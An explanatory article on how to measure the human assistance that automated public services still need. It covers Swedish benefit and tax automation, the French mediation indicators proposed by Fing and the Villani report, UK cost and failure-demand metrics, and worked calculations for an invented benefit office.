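# Measuring the human assistance still needed by automated public services

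## What people still do in an automated public service

An automated public service is a government service in which a computer system makes some or all of the decisions on individual cases, such as how much tax a person owes, whether a parent gets a benefit or whether someone may learn to drive. Swedish agencies automated their first decisions in the 1970s, and in 2019 thirteen of them made 121 million of their 148 million decisions about people and companies fully automatically, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). None of those decisions used artificial intelligence. The systems apply rules that staff have translated from legislation into code, and systems of this kind make most of the automated government decisions that researchers have studied. Newer AI tools, such as language models that summarise a file or draft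 a letter, also count as automation, but they leave people with different work to do.

People still work alongside all of these systems. Caseworkers take the cases that the software cannot decide, staff at a counter or on the telephone explain the form, and a person usually has to correct wrong decisions. This work is the human assistance that the service still needs. Anyone who wants to know whether automation has saved labour needs to know how much of it there is, but it is hard to measure because it is spread across several offices with separate budgets, and some of it is done at home, where nobody records the hours.

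### One application, from arrival to decision

The full Swedish version of the same audit, Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), describes a general route that cases take through an automated process. The auditors found this route in all three services they examined closely: parental benefit, income tax and learner's driving permits.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency automated parental benefit, a payment for days spent at home with a child, in January 2014. In 2019, 99 percent of parents who applied did so online. The agency scans paper applications and loads their contents into the system. The online form has some programmed limits that block incorrect entries. After a parent applies, the system checks whether the parent belongs to the Swedish social insurance scheme, what the parent earns, whether the parent has a right to the benefit for this child,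 and whether another benefit already covers the same period. If the case passes every check, the system grants the benefit without a caseworker looking at it.

If the case fails a control, for instance because the parent's insurance status is unclear or both parents want the benefit for the same days, the system stops it and hands it to a caseworker. The caseworker can either finish the case and make the decision personally, or fix the problem, perhaps by settling the insurance question, and return the case to the system, which runs the controls again and makes the decision itself.

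In either case, the caseworker should not go through the whole application again. Staff at the Social Insurance Agency carry out only the steps the system flags, so they have fewer but harder steps. Riksrevisionen learned in interviews that some of them find it difficult to trust the software, so they repeat part of its work.

The parental benefit system never refuses an application, in whole or in part; a caseworker decides every case that the system cannot grant. The learner's permit system does not refuse anyone either, but it dismisses incomplete applications, for example when the applicant has not sent in an eyesight certificate after a wait of up to a month. Such a case can end without a caseworker even if the applicant only needed someone to explain which document was missing.

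The number of cases that stop for a caseworker depends partly on how the agency designs its software, as well as on how difficult people's circumstances are. The system usually handles cases with clear conditions, and staff handle those that need judgement, investigation or more information. But the Transport Agency, which issues learner's permits, has set its checks so that the slightest deviation stops a case. Caseworkers therefore handle applicants with certain medical diagnoses that are not grounds for refusal, because the check of the health declaration registers them as deviations. Changing this would require reprogramming, and the head of the driving licence department told the auditors that the agency had lacked the resources to automate further in recent years. At the Tax Agency, a few words in the "other information" field are enough to send a tax return to a caseworker.

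### Automated decisions, automated processes and advisory tools

A decision is fully automated when no caseworker takes any action between the arrival of the case and the decision. An automated *process* can produce both fully automated decisions and decisions that caseworkers make, and people who discuss "automated" benefits usually mean the process. In 2019, the system for parental benefit decided 56 percent of cases by itself, and caseworkers worked on the rest. A process's automation rate is the share of its decisions that are fully automated. In the Swedish survey, this rate ranged from below 20 percent in several processes to 100 percent in others. If a caseworker repairs a case and returns it to the system, the decision does not count as fully automated, even though the system makes it.

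An advisory tool gathers or produces the material for a decision that a caseworker then makes. Riksrevisionen left such tools out of its audit, with one exception. The Swedish Council for Higher Education runs an automated process that prepares decisions which universities then formally make, and the auditors treated it as equivalent to automated decision-making. That seems reasonable, because one can infer little about how much human work went into a decision from who formally made it. The same caution applies to an AI tool that recommends an outcome to a caseworker, who may study the file for an hour or approve the recommendation in seconds.

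### Four kinds of human work

**Case handling** is the work staff do on cases the system cannot decide by itself, such as finding out whether a newly arrived parent belongs to the Swedish insurance scheme. This should be the easiest work to count, because the agency employs the staff and pays them from its administrative budget. Even so, the Swedish Tax Agency did not track how many staff worked on income tax, and produced a figure for 2019 only when the auditors asked for one.

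In Riksrevisionen's survey, one of the main reasons agencies gave for why people still handle cases was that some rules are too complex to automate. Several agencies also cited outdated IT systems or case volumes too small to justify the effort.

**User help** ("mediation" in a French proposal for indicators) means explaining, advising and filling in forms with people. A librarian who helps a pensioner log in to an online tax account is giving user help, and so is the agency's own telephone adviser. The agency pays the adviser, the municipality pays the librarian, and charities fund such help through donations or grants. When the pensioner's daughter gives the same help, it appears in no one's budget.

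Online forms can also move effort to the user. The Swedish tax service rejects online returns with missing entries or sums that don't add up, and the Tax Agency estimates that paper returns contain five times as many errors of this type. Blocking these errors saves caseworkers some time, but somebody still has to find the right figure, and users who cannot do it alone need help. Riksrevisionen's audit questions dealt with efficiency, correctness and legal certainty, not user help, so its findings contain little evidence about the effort and help that users need.

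**Checking** is human review of automated decisions or of an AI tool's output. A caseworker might pick a parental benefit payment at random and ask the employer whether the parent was at work that day. Agency staff do most of the checking at the agency's expense, while outside auditors have their own budgets. In the three Swedish services, much of the checking covers the systems rather than individual cases. IT staff run tests, and others monitor whether the numbers of incoming and decided cases look normal. In 2019, for example, IT staff and caseworkers at the Transport Agency noticed a serious performance problem partly because the queues had grown abnormally long.

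It is much less suited to catching a single wrong payment that the software has processed as designed. In 2016, staff at the Social Insurance Agency examined 1,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases and found errors in ten percent of the cases and two percent of the days paid. Applicants had made these errors, some deliberately and some not. Six years after automation, the agency had still not made random or risk-based checks a permanent part of the process. At the Tax Agency, the number of returns that staff check depends on both the assessed risk and the resources available, and caseworkers skipped some of the checks that the system assigned to them. A small number of checking hours may therefore mean either that a service needs little checking or that it gets less than it needs.

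**Rework** is the correction of wrong decisions, including appeals, reassessments and repayments. Suppose the agency finds out a year later that the parent did work on some of the days in question. A caseworker reopens the case, calculates the debt and answers the parent's objections, all at the agency's expense. If the parent appeals to a court, the court pays part of the cost, and the parent also spends time on the appeal, perhaps with help from a relative or an adviser.

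These kinds of work affect one another. A person who gets no help with a form is more likely to make a mistake that stops the case or leads to a wrong decision, and an error that no one checks for may require rework later or never be found. An agency can therefore cut its own hours without reducing the total hours of human work. Shifted work is human assistance that moves from the agency to users, families, charities or other public bodies. Unmet need is help that users needed but nobody gave, and it does not appear in any record of staff time.

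### Human involvement that the law requires

Some human work remains because the law requires it, though less strictly than many people assume. In the European Union, the central rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Benefit and tax decisions clearly can have such effects. The text in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* allows solely automated decisions of this kind when a contract makes them necessary, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises them.

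Public agencies will usually rely on legal authorisation for automated decisions. For decisions made under a contract or with consent, Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it leaves the safeguards to that law. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, states only that these safeguards "may include" the right to human intervention. Whether a benefit applicant can insist on human intervention therefore depends largely on national legislation. Sweden's general law on public administration has expressly permitted automated decisions since 2018, but Riksrevisionen reported doubts about whether that provision fully satisfies the GDPR's exception.

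National law can also require a person more directly. Under Swedish rules, a reassessment of a tax decision must name the person who made it, and the Tax Agency considers this an obstacle to automating reassessments that software could otherwise handle.

Article 22 still applies in its existing form, but it may change. The European Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, and the digital rights network EDRi regarded the change as a weakening. By spring 2026 a draft compromise among member states no longer contained that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the EU institutions come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

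The EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national authorities were late. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

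Much of today's automation will probably stay outside the AI Act. The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. This seems to describe the parental benefit system, but the boundary is not sharp, and the 2026 regulation counts expert and knowledge-based systems among AI technologies. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 sets a minimum number of staff or obliges an agency to help anyone with a form, so most user help depends on policy and money.

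### Two expectations

Many people expect automation to reduce the need for staff. If the system grants the straightforward applications, caseworkers have fewer to process, and the agency can employ fewer of them or give them other tasks. Others expect automation to make human contact more necessary, because the remaining cases are the difficult ones, some users cannot manage an online service alone, and a software fault can produce many wrong decisions before anyone notices.

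The first expectation is mainly about case handling and the second is mostly about user help, checking and rework, so both could be true of the same service. Caseworkers' hours might fall while calls, visits to charities and appeals increased. An agency that counted only its caseworkers' hours would miss that increase.

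## The French proposal to measure human help

In June 2017, Fing, a French think tank on digital technology, outlined a proposal to measure user help directly, as a share of a service's money or staff. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, took up the idea in his March 2018 report to the government on artificial intelligence. Both used the word "mediation" for user help, and both had rule-based systems in mind as well as AI.

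### Fing's mediation percentage

Fing launched its NosSystèmes ("our systems") project in September 2016 with researchers and the SGMAP, the government office then in charge of modernising the administration. According to Fing's project sheet, *Nossystèmes*, the aim was to make technical systems easier to understand for the people subject to their calculations. One test case was Admission Post-Bac, the state platform that assigned school leavers to places in higher education.

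The project's starting point was that users usually cannot reach anyone. Guillaud and Marcou (2017) argued in *Rendre la complexité intelligible ou de la régulation des algorithmes* that nobody takes responsibility for a system's results if users have no one to talk to about them, and that an email address for reporting bugs would not be enough. They quoted Bénédicte Roullier, who ran the digital administration department at the SGMAP, as saying that users want a dialogue, partly because their questions are often so complex that only a human can understand them.

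Guillaud and Marcou then asked how much of a project's budget goes to mediation, or human relations, given the economies of scale that technical systems bring. They also asked whether a quality label could be based on that share, or on the duties of the staff who deal with users, with steps at 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. They did not explain why they chose those steps, and they gave no figure for any existing service.

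They also did not fully specify the calculation. They asked for a percentage of the project's budget in one place and of the team's budget in another. The second percentage would be higher if the project's budget also covered software and servers that the team's did not. Their examples of mediation included forums and knowledge bases as well as telephone lines, so some of the money counted as "human" could be spent on web pages.

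### A scale from no help to compensation

Alongside the percentage, Guillaud and Marcou proposed a scale that rates how a service responds to its users.

| Level | What users can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | No help, and even information is hard to find |
| 1 | A contact outside the system, such as an email address, a freephone number or a "panic button" |
| 2 | Self-help systems |
| 3 | Personalised replies |
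| 4 | Organised help from several sources, with an obligation to reply |
| 5 | Help that also reaches users outside the system |
| 6 | A right to contest and change the result, and compensation |

They had not decided whether an outside body should award the levels or services should rate themselves. For 2017–18 they planned to refine the scale and were looking for organisations willing to test their ideas.

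The scale does not measure how much work people do. A telephone line with trained advisers counts as level 1, while a self-help page counts as level 2. Personalised replies may come from a caseworker or, today, a language model. An agency could therefore close its telephone line, install software that answers each user individually and move up two levels with fewer staff. A high level may still mean better help, but knowing how much of it people provide would also require budget or staff figures.

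Guillaud and Marcou held that whenever organisations extend their use of calculation, they should also extend the rights of the people it affects. Level 6 is the only level that requires rework, which means an agency has to reopen a decision, correct it and pay for the harm. An agency can reach level 5 through user help alone.

### The grid in the Villani report

Villani's team wanted automated public services to guarantee users at least two things. Under the "identification principle", people have the right to know whether they are dealing with a civil servant or a virtual assistant. Under the principle of recourse to a human, they can turn to a person if there is an error or they have trouble using the service. The team thought users would accept automated decisions only if this access to a person was organised.

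The grid was supposed to determine how much help each service owed its users. An agency with a system that makes decisions, or helps staff make them, would first measure the quality of the help it already offers. It would then assess how much help the service needs in order to work properly, and on that basis set three percentages:

- the share of the service's initial budget to spend on mediation;
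- the share of the savings from automation to spend on digital mediation, inside or outside the administration;
- the share of staff, of their working time or of both to devote to mediation and human support.

The budget and staff percentages measure the shares devoted to helping users. In the French text, the savings percentage measures how much of the savings from automation is reinvested in that help. English readers can easily miss this because the AI for Humanity edition describes savings that result from "automatic funding of digital meditation initiatives", which reverses cause and effect and mistranslates "mediation" as "meditation".

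This reinvestment share goes further than Fing's proposal. Guillaud and Marcou mentioned economies of scale as a reason to ask about the budget, while Villani's team treated them as a source of money. Because the money could also go outside the administration, an agency might pay a charity or a library for help that its own online service makes necessary. A year later, the Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles complaints about public services, warned the state against leaving charities to support users. Its report, *Dématérialisation et inégalités d'accès aux services publics* (2019), also called for massive investment in the move to online services.

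The three percentages are targets that an agency sets for itself, and they become measurements only if it later publishes what it spent. Villani's team suggested no values for them and dropped Fing's steps of 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The team also did not explain how an agency should turn an assessment of need into a percentage. It left that to the future grid, for which it referred readers to Fing's work.

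They also reproduced Fing's scale in a box, but only up to level 5. Suppose a system refuses someone a benefit because of a wrong income figure. On the shortened scale, the agency can reach the highest level by explaining the refusal promptly wherever the person asks about it, even if nobody corrects the figure. On Fing's full scale, the agency would also have to let the person contest the refusal, and then change the decision and offer compensation. Without level 6, the scale covers help for users but not rework, so an agency gets no credit for staff who correct errors. It also omits the compensation requirement, which would have given agencies a financial reason to prevent errors.

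The omission may simply be an abridgement. The French text introduces the levels as examples and ends the list with an ellipsis. The English edition leaves out the ellipsis, which makes level 5 look like the highest. Recourse to a human partly fills the gap because it applies when there is an error, but the person reached may not be able to change the decision.

### Why automation might increase the need for people

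Villani's team expected the need for human dialogue to grow as services moved online, and even more as agencies automated them. The AI for Humanity edition says the role of staff in assisting the public would become "all the more crucial". The team wanted software to handle data entry and information searches so that staff could concentrate on helping people in difficulty, and it called for training civil servants in this work on a massive scale.

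The AI for Humanity edition takes its evidence mainly from a survey that the Défenseur des droits published in February 2017. About 12 million people in France had difficulty with common administrative procedures, such as declaring their income online or filling in a form. About 12 percent of users gave up on a procedure as a result. The share was 36 percent in the justice system, 14 percent for the Trésor public, which collects taxes, and 13 percent for social security bodies. On the next page, the edition gives the rate for tax collection as 12 percent, without explaining the difference.

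These figures are good evidence that many people needed help and did not get enough of it, but weak evidence that automation increases the need. The survey did not compare people before and after an agency automated its decisions, or users of automated services with users of manual ones. It was about procedures, and either a caseworker or an automated system may decide an application made through a difficult online form. Villani's team moved from online forms to automated decisions with the words "a fortiori" and offered no separate evidence.

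The team's explanation of why people give up suggests that automation could also reduce the need for help. They blamed missing information, repeated requests for the same documents, unprocessed files and the number of different offices. An agency that obtains documents directly from another agency removes one of these obstacles without an adviser's help. The team also proposed an AI platform, described in the AI for Humanity edition, that would translate users' needs into administrative language, help them with forms and complete some tasks for them. Where necessary, it would refer them to further online help or an expert. The report contains no trial that could show whether such a platform would leave human advisers with more or less work.

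The Défenseur des droits (2025) has since repeated the survey. It concluded that the state had moved services online too quickly and with too little support, although the move was significant progress for some users. This conclusion strengthens the case for more user help, but it again concerns online access more than automated decisions.

### What became of the grid

There is no sign that any French administration adopted the grid or publishes any of the three percentages. This may be partly because nobody was assigned to develop it. DREETS Centre-Val de Loire's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018) describes plans for an interministerial coordinator and a shared team of about thirty people to advise administrations on AI, but its passage on the grid mentions no role for either and no deadline.

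Later reviews of AI in the French state did not revive the proposal. When the Cour des comptes (2024), the national audit court, examined AI at the finance ministry, it found shared principles but no binding rules, and a need for an evaluation tool. The auditors drew up their own grid to rate how mature the ministry's AI systems are in terms of trust. In April 2026, three government inspectorates reported on AI across the administration in *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026). They counted gains in time and quality, fewer errors and better working conditions, and recommended adapting MAREVA, the state's method for assessing the value of digital projects. They did not propose that agencies reserve a share of budgets, savings or staff time for user help, although one of their thirteen proposals was that project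 leaders involve users in evaluating the gains.

French policy reflects the principles behind the grid more than its percentages. The official principles for online procedures from DINUM, the state's digital directorate, require agencies to tell users when an algorithm is involved in processing their file and to publish the rules. This is close to the identification principle, but it covers the processing of files rather than whether the user is talking to a person or a chatbot. On recourse to a human, a report by the French Sénat records that the courts have recognised a right to use several channels for complex procedures. Since January 2020, the state has also opened France services centres, where people can get help with several public bodies in one place. *Accompagner les personnes en difficulté avec le numérique* (2023), by the Défenseur des droits, presents these centres as the response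 to that institution's call to keep several ways of reaching public services.

### What the French state measures instead

DINUM has run a public dashboard of online procedures, now called "Vos démarches essentielles" ("your essential procedures"), since 2019. It covers 250 procedures that have more than 200,000 users a year or give access to national financial aid, according to the Gouvernement français (2025). *Améliorer les démarches en ligne*, a January 2022 progress sheet from DITP, the directorate for public transformation, lists the availability of human assistance as one of the dashboard's seven quality criteria. The sheet gives results for several other criteria but not for human assistance. For example, 79 percent of the procedures worked well on a mobile phone and 76 percent accepted the state's common login.

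DINUM added requirements in July 2023, after noting that 32 percent of adults had given up on an online procedure in 2021. Its *Cadre interministériel pour améliorer la qualité des démarches essentielles numériques* (2023), a note to the heads of ministry administrations, required every service on the dashboard to display a telephone number and a physical counter, and to offer an alternative to the online route unless the Ministry for Public Transformation and the Civil Service granted an exemption. Services also had to measure what share of their users needed help, and whether staff help was reachable and effective.

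The share of users who need help is in one respect a better starting point than Villani's percentages, because it describes demand. An agency that spends 5 percent of its budget on help cannot tell from that figure alone whether it is spending enough. However, the share is based on answers that services collect through an online feedback button, "Je donne mon avis" ("I give my opinion"). People who never reached the website or who gave up early are less likely to click on it, so the result probably understates unmet need.

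The same note sets a target for more than 80 percent of users to choose the online route, which DINUM treats as proof that a service suits its public. This target could conflict with good help, because the share could also rise if an agency closed a counter or made its telephone line harder to reach. DINUM relies on published results and discussions with ministries, and does not check new projects against its targets in advance.

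The note contains percentages of staff, but they concern training. Half of the 20,000 people who work on the state's digital products were to take a course in design and accessibility by the end of 2023, and all of them by 2027. Better design may well reduce the number of people who need help, but these percentages do not measure how many staff are available to help those who still need it.

Services Publics+, a quality programme for public services, measures how easily people can reach an agency and how satisfied they are. The government told a member of the Assemblée nationale that public services have committed to answering 85 percent of calls and that the programme's website publishes each service's results. In a survey for the programme, the DITP (2025) found that 69 percent of people were satisfied with their contacts over the previous year and 11 percent were dissatisfied. The survey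 also has five indicators for comparing services, including processing times, ease of access and simplicity. A DITP guide adds counts of website visits, online procedures and interactions with staff. These counts are of little use for measuring human work without knowing how long an interaction takes.

All these measures can improve without more human help. Letier and colleagues report that chatbots have sharply reduced the share of lost calls to some town halls. In Plaisir, a town west of Paris, it fell from 55 to 8 percent. More callers now get an answer, which is an improvement if the chatbot can deal with their question. But the rate of lost calls does not measure how much time the town's staff spend helping residents, which may have risen or fallen.

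## How the indicators are calculated and where they mislead

To calculate an indicator from a proposal like the French one, an agency has to divide one quantity by another, and much of the difficulty arises because the denominator changes after automation.

| Indicator | Formula | Data the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | Decisions without any caseworker action ÷ all decisions in the process | A log of staff actions on each case |
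| Staff hours per decision | Hours of case handling, user help, checking and rework ÷ decisions | Time records for each kind of work |
| Cost per decision | Administrative cost of the process ÷ decisions | Accounts that separate this process from others |
| User-help share | Hours (or money) for user help ÷ all staff hours (or the whole budget) | Time records or accounts that separate help from case handling |
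| Reinvestment share | Savings spent on user help ÷ all savings from automation | Spending before and after, and a rule for what counts as a saving |
| Failure demand, as a share | Contacts caused by failures, delays, errors or progress-chasing ÷ all contacts | The reason for each contact |
| Digital containment | Online sessions with no later call ÷ all online sessions | Records that link a user's sessions to the same user's calls |

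Staff hours, cost per decision, the user-help share and the reinvestment share all measure work the agency supplied. The automation rate counts decisions, regardless of how much caseworker time each one took. Failure demand and digital containment come somewhat closer to measuring need because they are based on what users do, but they miss anyone who never logged in or got through. The French requirement to find out what share of users needed help comes closer still.

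Records of staff time are the scarcest of these data. Agencies often have processing times instead, meaning the days between an application and a decision, but these are a poor substitute. Riksrevisionen reports that fully automated decisions on Swedish parental benefit took 3.1 days on average in 2019, although they required no caseworker time. All three agencies that the auditors examined lacked even processing times for the years before automation, so nobody could tell whether the averages had fallen.

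### An invented benefit office

A hypothetical office decides 100,000 cases a year. Of these, 60,000 are simple and take a caseworker 40 minutes each, or 40,000 hours. The other 40,000 are hard and take 90 minutes each, which adds 60,000 hours. One user in ten also needs half an hour of help, which adds another 5,000 hours. The office then installs a rule-based system that decides every simple case. In this example, an hour of staff time costs €50, the system costs €500,000 a year to run, and nobody does any checking or rework yet.

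| | Before | After, same help | After, 14% need help | After, no help offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Case-handling hours | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| User-help hours supplied | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Total staff hours | 105,000 | 65,000 | 67,000 | 60,000 |
| Minutes per manual case | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Staff minutes per decision | 63 | 39 | 40 | 36 |
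| User-help share of hours | 4.8% | 7.7% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Cost per decision | €52.50 | €37.50 | €38.50 | €35.00 |
| User-help hours needed | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |

With help unchanged, the system makes 60 percent of the decisions but total staff hours fall by only 38 percent. The simple cases took less time than average to begin with, and automating them does nothing to the hours of help. The fall equals the automation rate, times the length of an automated case relative to the average case, times the share of case handling in all staff hours:

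0.60 × (40 ÷ 60) × (100,000 ÷ 105,000) = 0.38

An agency that forecasts staff savings directly from the automation rate will overestimate them whenever the system takes the quick cases, which it usually does. The agency can also underestimate savings, because cases that caseworkers repair and return to the system count as manual. If half of the hard cases needed only a 20-minute repair, case handling would drop to about 36,700 hours, but the automation rate would still be 60 percent.

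The user-help share rises from 4.8 to 7.7 percent although the same number of users get the same half hour of help. Judged by this share alone, the office would seem to have become more generous.

If the online form confuses more people and 14 percent of users need help, the office supplies 7,000 hours of help, 40 percent more than before, and the share reaches 10.4 percent. But the extra 2,000 hours use up only 5 percent of the case-handling hours saved. Help would cancel the saving only if 90 percent of users needed half an hour each. Total staff hours can therefore fall substantially even when many more people need help, at least where case handling was most of the work.

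In the last column, the office offers no help. Its user-help share is therefore zero and its cost per decision is the lowest in the table, but its users need just as much help as before.

### When the denominator changes

One survey can produce three different automation rates, depending on which decisions are counted and how the rate is averaged. In 2019, the 13 Swedish agencies surveyed fully automated 121 million decisions. These were 82 percent of all their decisions and 88 percent of the 137 million that went through an automated process. The average rate across their 112 automated processes was only 69 percent, apparently because that average gives small processes the same weight as large ones. Riksrevisionen inferred from the 69 percent that caseworkers decide just under a third of all cases, but by its own totals they decided 16 million of the 137 million, or 12 percent.

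Users can also change the denominator by applying more often. If everyone with a simple case in the invented office applied twice a year instead of once, the system would make 120,000 decisions and caseworkers 40,000. The automation rate would rise from 60 to 75 percent and staff time would fall from 39 to 24 minutes per decision, even though the staff would be doing the same work. Something similar happened in Sweden. Between 2014 and 2019, parental benefit decisions grew from 2.6 to 3.3 million a year, partly because parents needed more benefit and partly because they changed how they applied. The cost per decision fell from 269 to 197 kronor. The auditors linked this fall to the growing number of decisions, although total costs had also fallen. Cost per parent would be a steadier measure because it doesn't drop just because the same parent applies more often.

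Failure demand has the same weakness when an agency reports it as a share. Suppose the 10,000 users who need help each call twice, and 8,000 of their 20,000 calls are about delays or mistakes, so failure demand is 40 percent. If a new web page makes 8,000 of the other calls unnecessary, the share rises to 67 percent, even though the number of calls about delays or mistakes hasn't changed. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, expects its share to rise for this reason as simple queries move online, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024).

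Routine visits inflate digital containment. If all 100,000 users log in once to apply and 10,000 of them then call, containment is 90 percent. If every user also logs in three more times during the year to check for the decision, and nobody calls again, it rises to 97.5 percent. It would reach 100 percent if the office closed its telephone line. HMRC checks whether a user rings one of five main helplines within seven days, so it counts a user who writes a letter or gives up as a success.

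Most of these ambiguities disappear if the agency publishes the hours or the number of contacts beside the share. In the invented office, readers who saw "5,000 hours, 7.7 percent" next to last year's "5,000 hours, 4.8 percent" could tell that the share had risen while the hours had not. Readers also need the number of users, because totals rise and fall with the number of people who claim.

### Harder cases and slower staff

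In the example, automation raises the average time for a manual case from 60 to 90 minutes, so a caseworker closes two cases in three hours, down from three cases. Caseworkers are no slower than before, but the quick cases are gone and the average now covers only the hard ones. In real agencies, it is difficult to tell whether cases have become harder or staff have become slower. The National Audit Office found that HMRC could not establish how far its advisers' longer calls reflected harder questions and how far they reflected lower productivity.

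The agency can correct for this by holding the mix of cases fixed. It takes the cases that staff handled this year, works out how long the same types of case would have taken at the old speed, and divides the actual hours by that figure. For the invented office, the result is 60,000 ÷ (40,000 × 1.5) = 1.0, so productivity has not changed. If staff had spent 66,000 hours, the ratio would be 1.1, and the office would need to explain why the cases took 10% longer than they would have at the old speed.

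This only works if the agency timed each type of case before it automated. An agency without such records would need caseworkers to time a random sample of applications before the system goes live. The categories also have to be narrow enough that the cases in each are similar in difficulty. Otherwise, when a later version of the software takes over the easier half of the "hard" cases, the remaining ones are harder on average, and the ratio rises again through no fault of the staff.

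Failure demand figures also depend on how staff classify each contact. Seddon (2009), in *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)*, defined failure demand from the customer's side, as contact that arises because an organisation did not do something or did not do it right. This includes a call to ask about the progress of a planning application, even if the adviser answers at once and the caller is satisfied. Staff tend to record such a call as useful work. Seddon thought this explained one county council's suspiciously low figure of 15 percent, and had also seen managers lower the count by having staff tell customers not to call back. Seddon, a consultant who advises organisations on the problem, put the true figure in some councils and police forces as high as 80 or 90 percent, but gave no data. HMRC's definition is broad in a different way, because it includes penalties that follow from customers'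 own errors and calls chasing progress before HMRC's deadline has passed. Two agencies' percentages are therefore hard to compare, but one agency can follow its own over time if it keeps the definition fixed and has someone outside the call centre reclassify a sample of calls.

### Costs that fall outside the formula

The cost per decision depends on which costs an agency includes. *Measuring cost per transaction*, a guide for UK government services, divides the total cost of a service through all channels by the number of completed transactions. The total includes help for people who cannot use the online service alone, as well as a share of overheads, buildings and top management. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) excludes corporate overheads, buildings and appeals, so an automated service that prompts many appeals looks no more expensive than one that decides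 correctly.

*Measuring cost per transaction* divides shared costs among services according to their full-time equivalents, which can show a saving even when total spending has not changed. At 1,500 hours per person a year, the invented office has about 70 full-time equivalents before automation and 43 afterwards. If it shares a building with another service of 70 people and the rent is €1 million, its share of the rent falls from €500,000 to about €380,000, while the other service pays about €120,000 more for the same rooms. For a shared call centre, the guide splits the cost by the time advisers spend on each service's calls. This is a better rule for user help because it charges each service according to the work done for it.

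Accounting changes can also make an indicator misleading. The Swedish Tax Agency's cost per decision on private income tax fell by 35 percent between 2015 and 2019. Part of the reduction in costs came from a change in how the agency recorded them internally, and the Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) could not find out how large that part was.

When the office in the example stops offering help, it cuts its own work by 5,000 hours. If relatives and charities then spend 2,000 hours on the forms, total human assistance has fallen by only 3,000 hours, because the other 2,000 have shifted to them. Seddon argued that HMRC's failures created this kind of work for councils, social landlords, charities, legal services and the courts. Those bodies could report how much of their work comes from another agency's service, although an adviser who helps someone with rent, tax and a benefit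 in one visit may find it hard to divide the time between them. Information about help from families can only come from the users themselves.

### Help supplied and help needed

The hours of help users need are the sum of the hours the agency supplies, the hours other people supply, and the hours that go unmet. Time records show only the agency's hours. At the invented office that offers no help, users need 5,000 hours. The office supplies none of these, other people supply 2,000, and 3,000 go unmet.

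Unmet need can even make the other indicators look better. Suppose that without help, 10,000 people with hard cases give up before a caseworker sees their application. The office now makes 90,000 decisions and spends 45,000 hours on them. Because these people dropped out, the automation rate rises from 60 to 67 percent and the cost per decision falls from €35 to about €31.

One official indicator does count them. *Measuring completion rate*, another UK guide, defines the rate as completed digital transactions divided by all those started, including transactions where somebody supports the user. The office's rate would be 90 percent, but that figure does not distinguish people who stopped because they needed help from people who stopped because they learned they were ineligible. The office has to ask users why they stopped.

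The survey also has to include people who gave up. Suppose 5,000 of the 90,000 users who finished needed help, as did 5,000 of the 10,000 who gave up. A survey of finishers alone would show that 5.6 percent needed help, and the office would estimate the need at 2,500 hours. Including those who gave up doubles the estimate to 5,000 hours. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would contain only about 100 people who gave up, so it is more efficient to interview 500 from each group and weight the answers by each group's share of applicants, which gives 0.9 × 5.6 percent + 0.1 × 50 percent = 10 percent. If interviewers also ask who helped and for how long, the office can use the answers to estimate shifted work.

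People differ in what they call needing help, and some who say they needed it managed without it. This makes the result unreliable as an exact number of hours, but it matters less when the same question is asked every year to track the trend. A larger problem is that the measure misses people who never start an application. HMRC has an estimate of how many customers could need assistance online, but it does not know how many of them need to deal with HMRC at all. Finding non-applicants requires population data or interviews outside the service, and is expensive enough that an agency might do it only every few years.

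The need for help can also change. If the office rewrites the confusing question in its form, fewer users may need an adviser, and the user-help share will fall. The share also falls when the office stops answering the telephone, even though users still need help, and only the survey can be used to distinguish the two cases.

### Corrections that arrive years later

The example so far assumes that the invented system makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it decides 2 percent of the simple cases wrongly, which makes 1,200 errors a year, and that a caseworker needs five hours to correct each one, including reopening the file, recalculating the benefit and dealing with the objection. The corrections take 6,000 hours, or 15 percent of the case-handling time saved. If the errors are discovered three years later, the first year's accounts show the whole saving and none of the correction. The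 hours are counted in a later year, whose own decisions may all be correct, and some of them are charged to a court's budget.

The comparison has to allow for caseworkers' mistakes as well. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* subtracts the number of errors after automation from the number before, then multiplies the difference by the average cost of reprocessing an error. If staff used to get 1 percent of simple cases wrong, the system has added 600 errors and 3,000 hours of rework.

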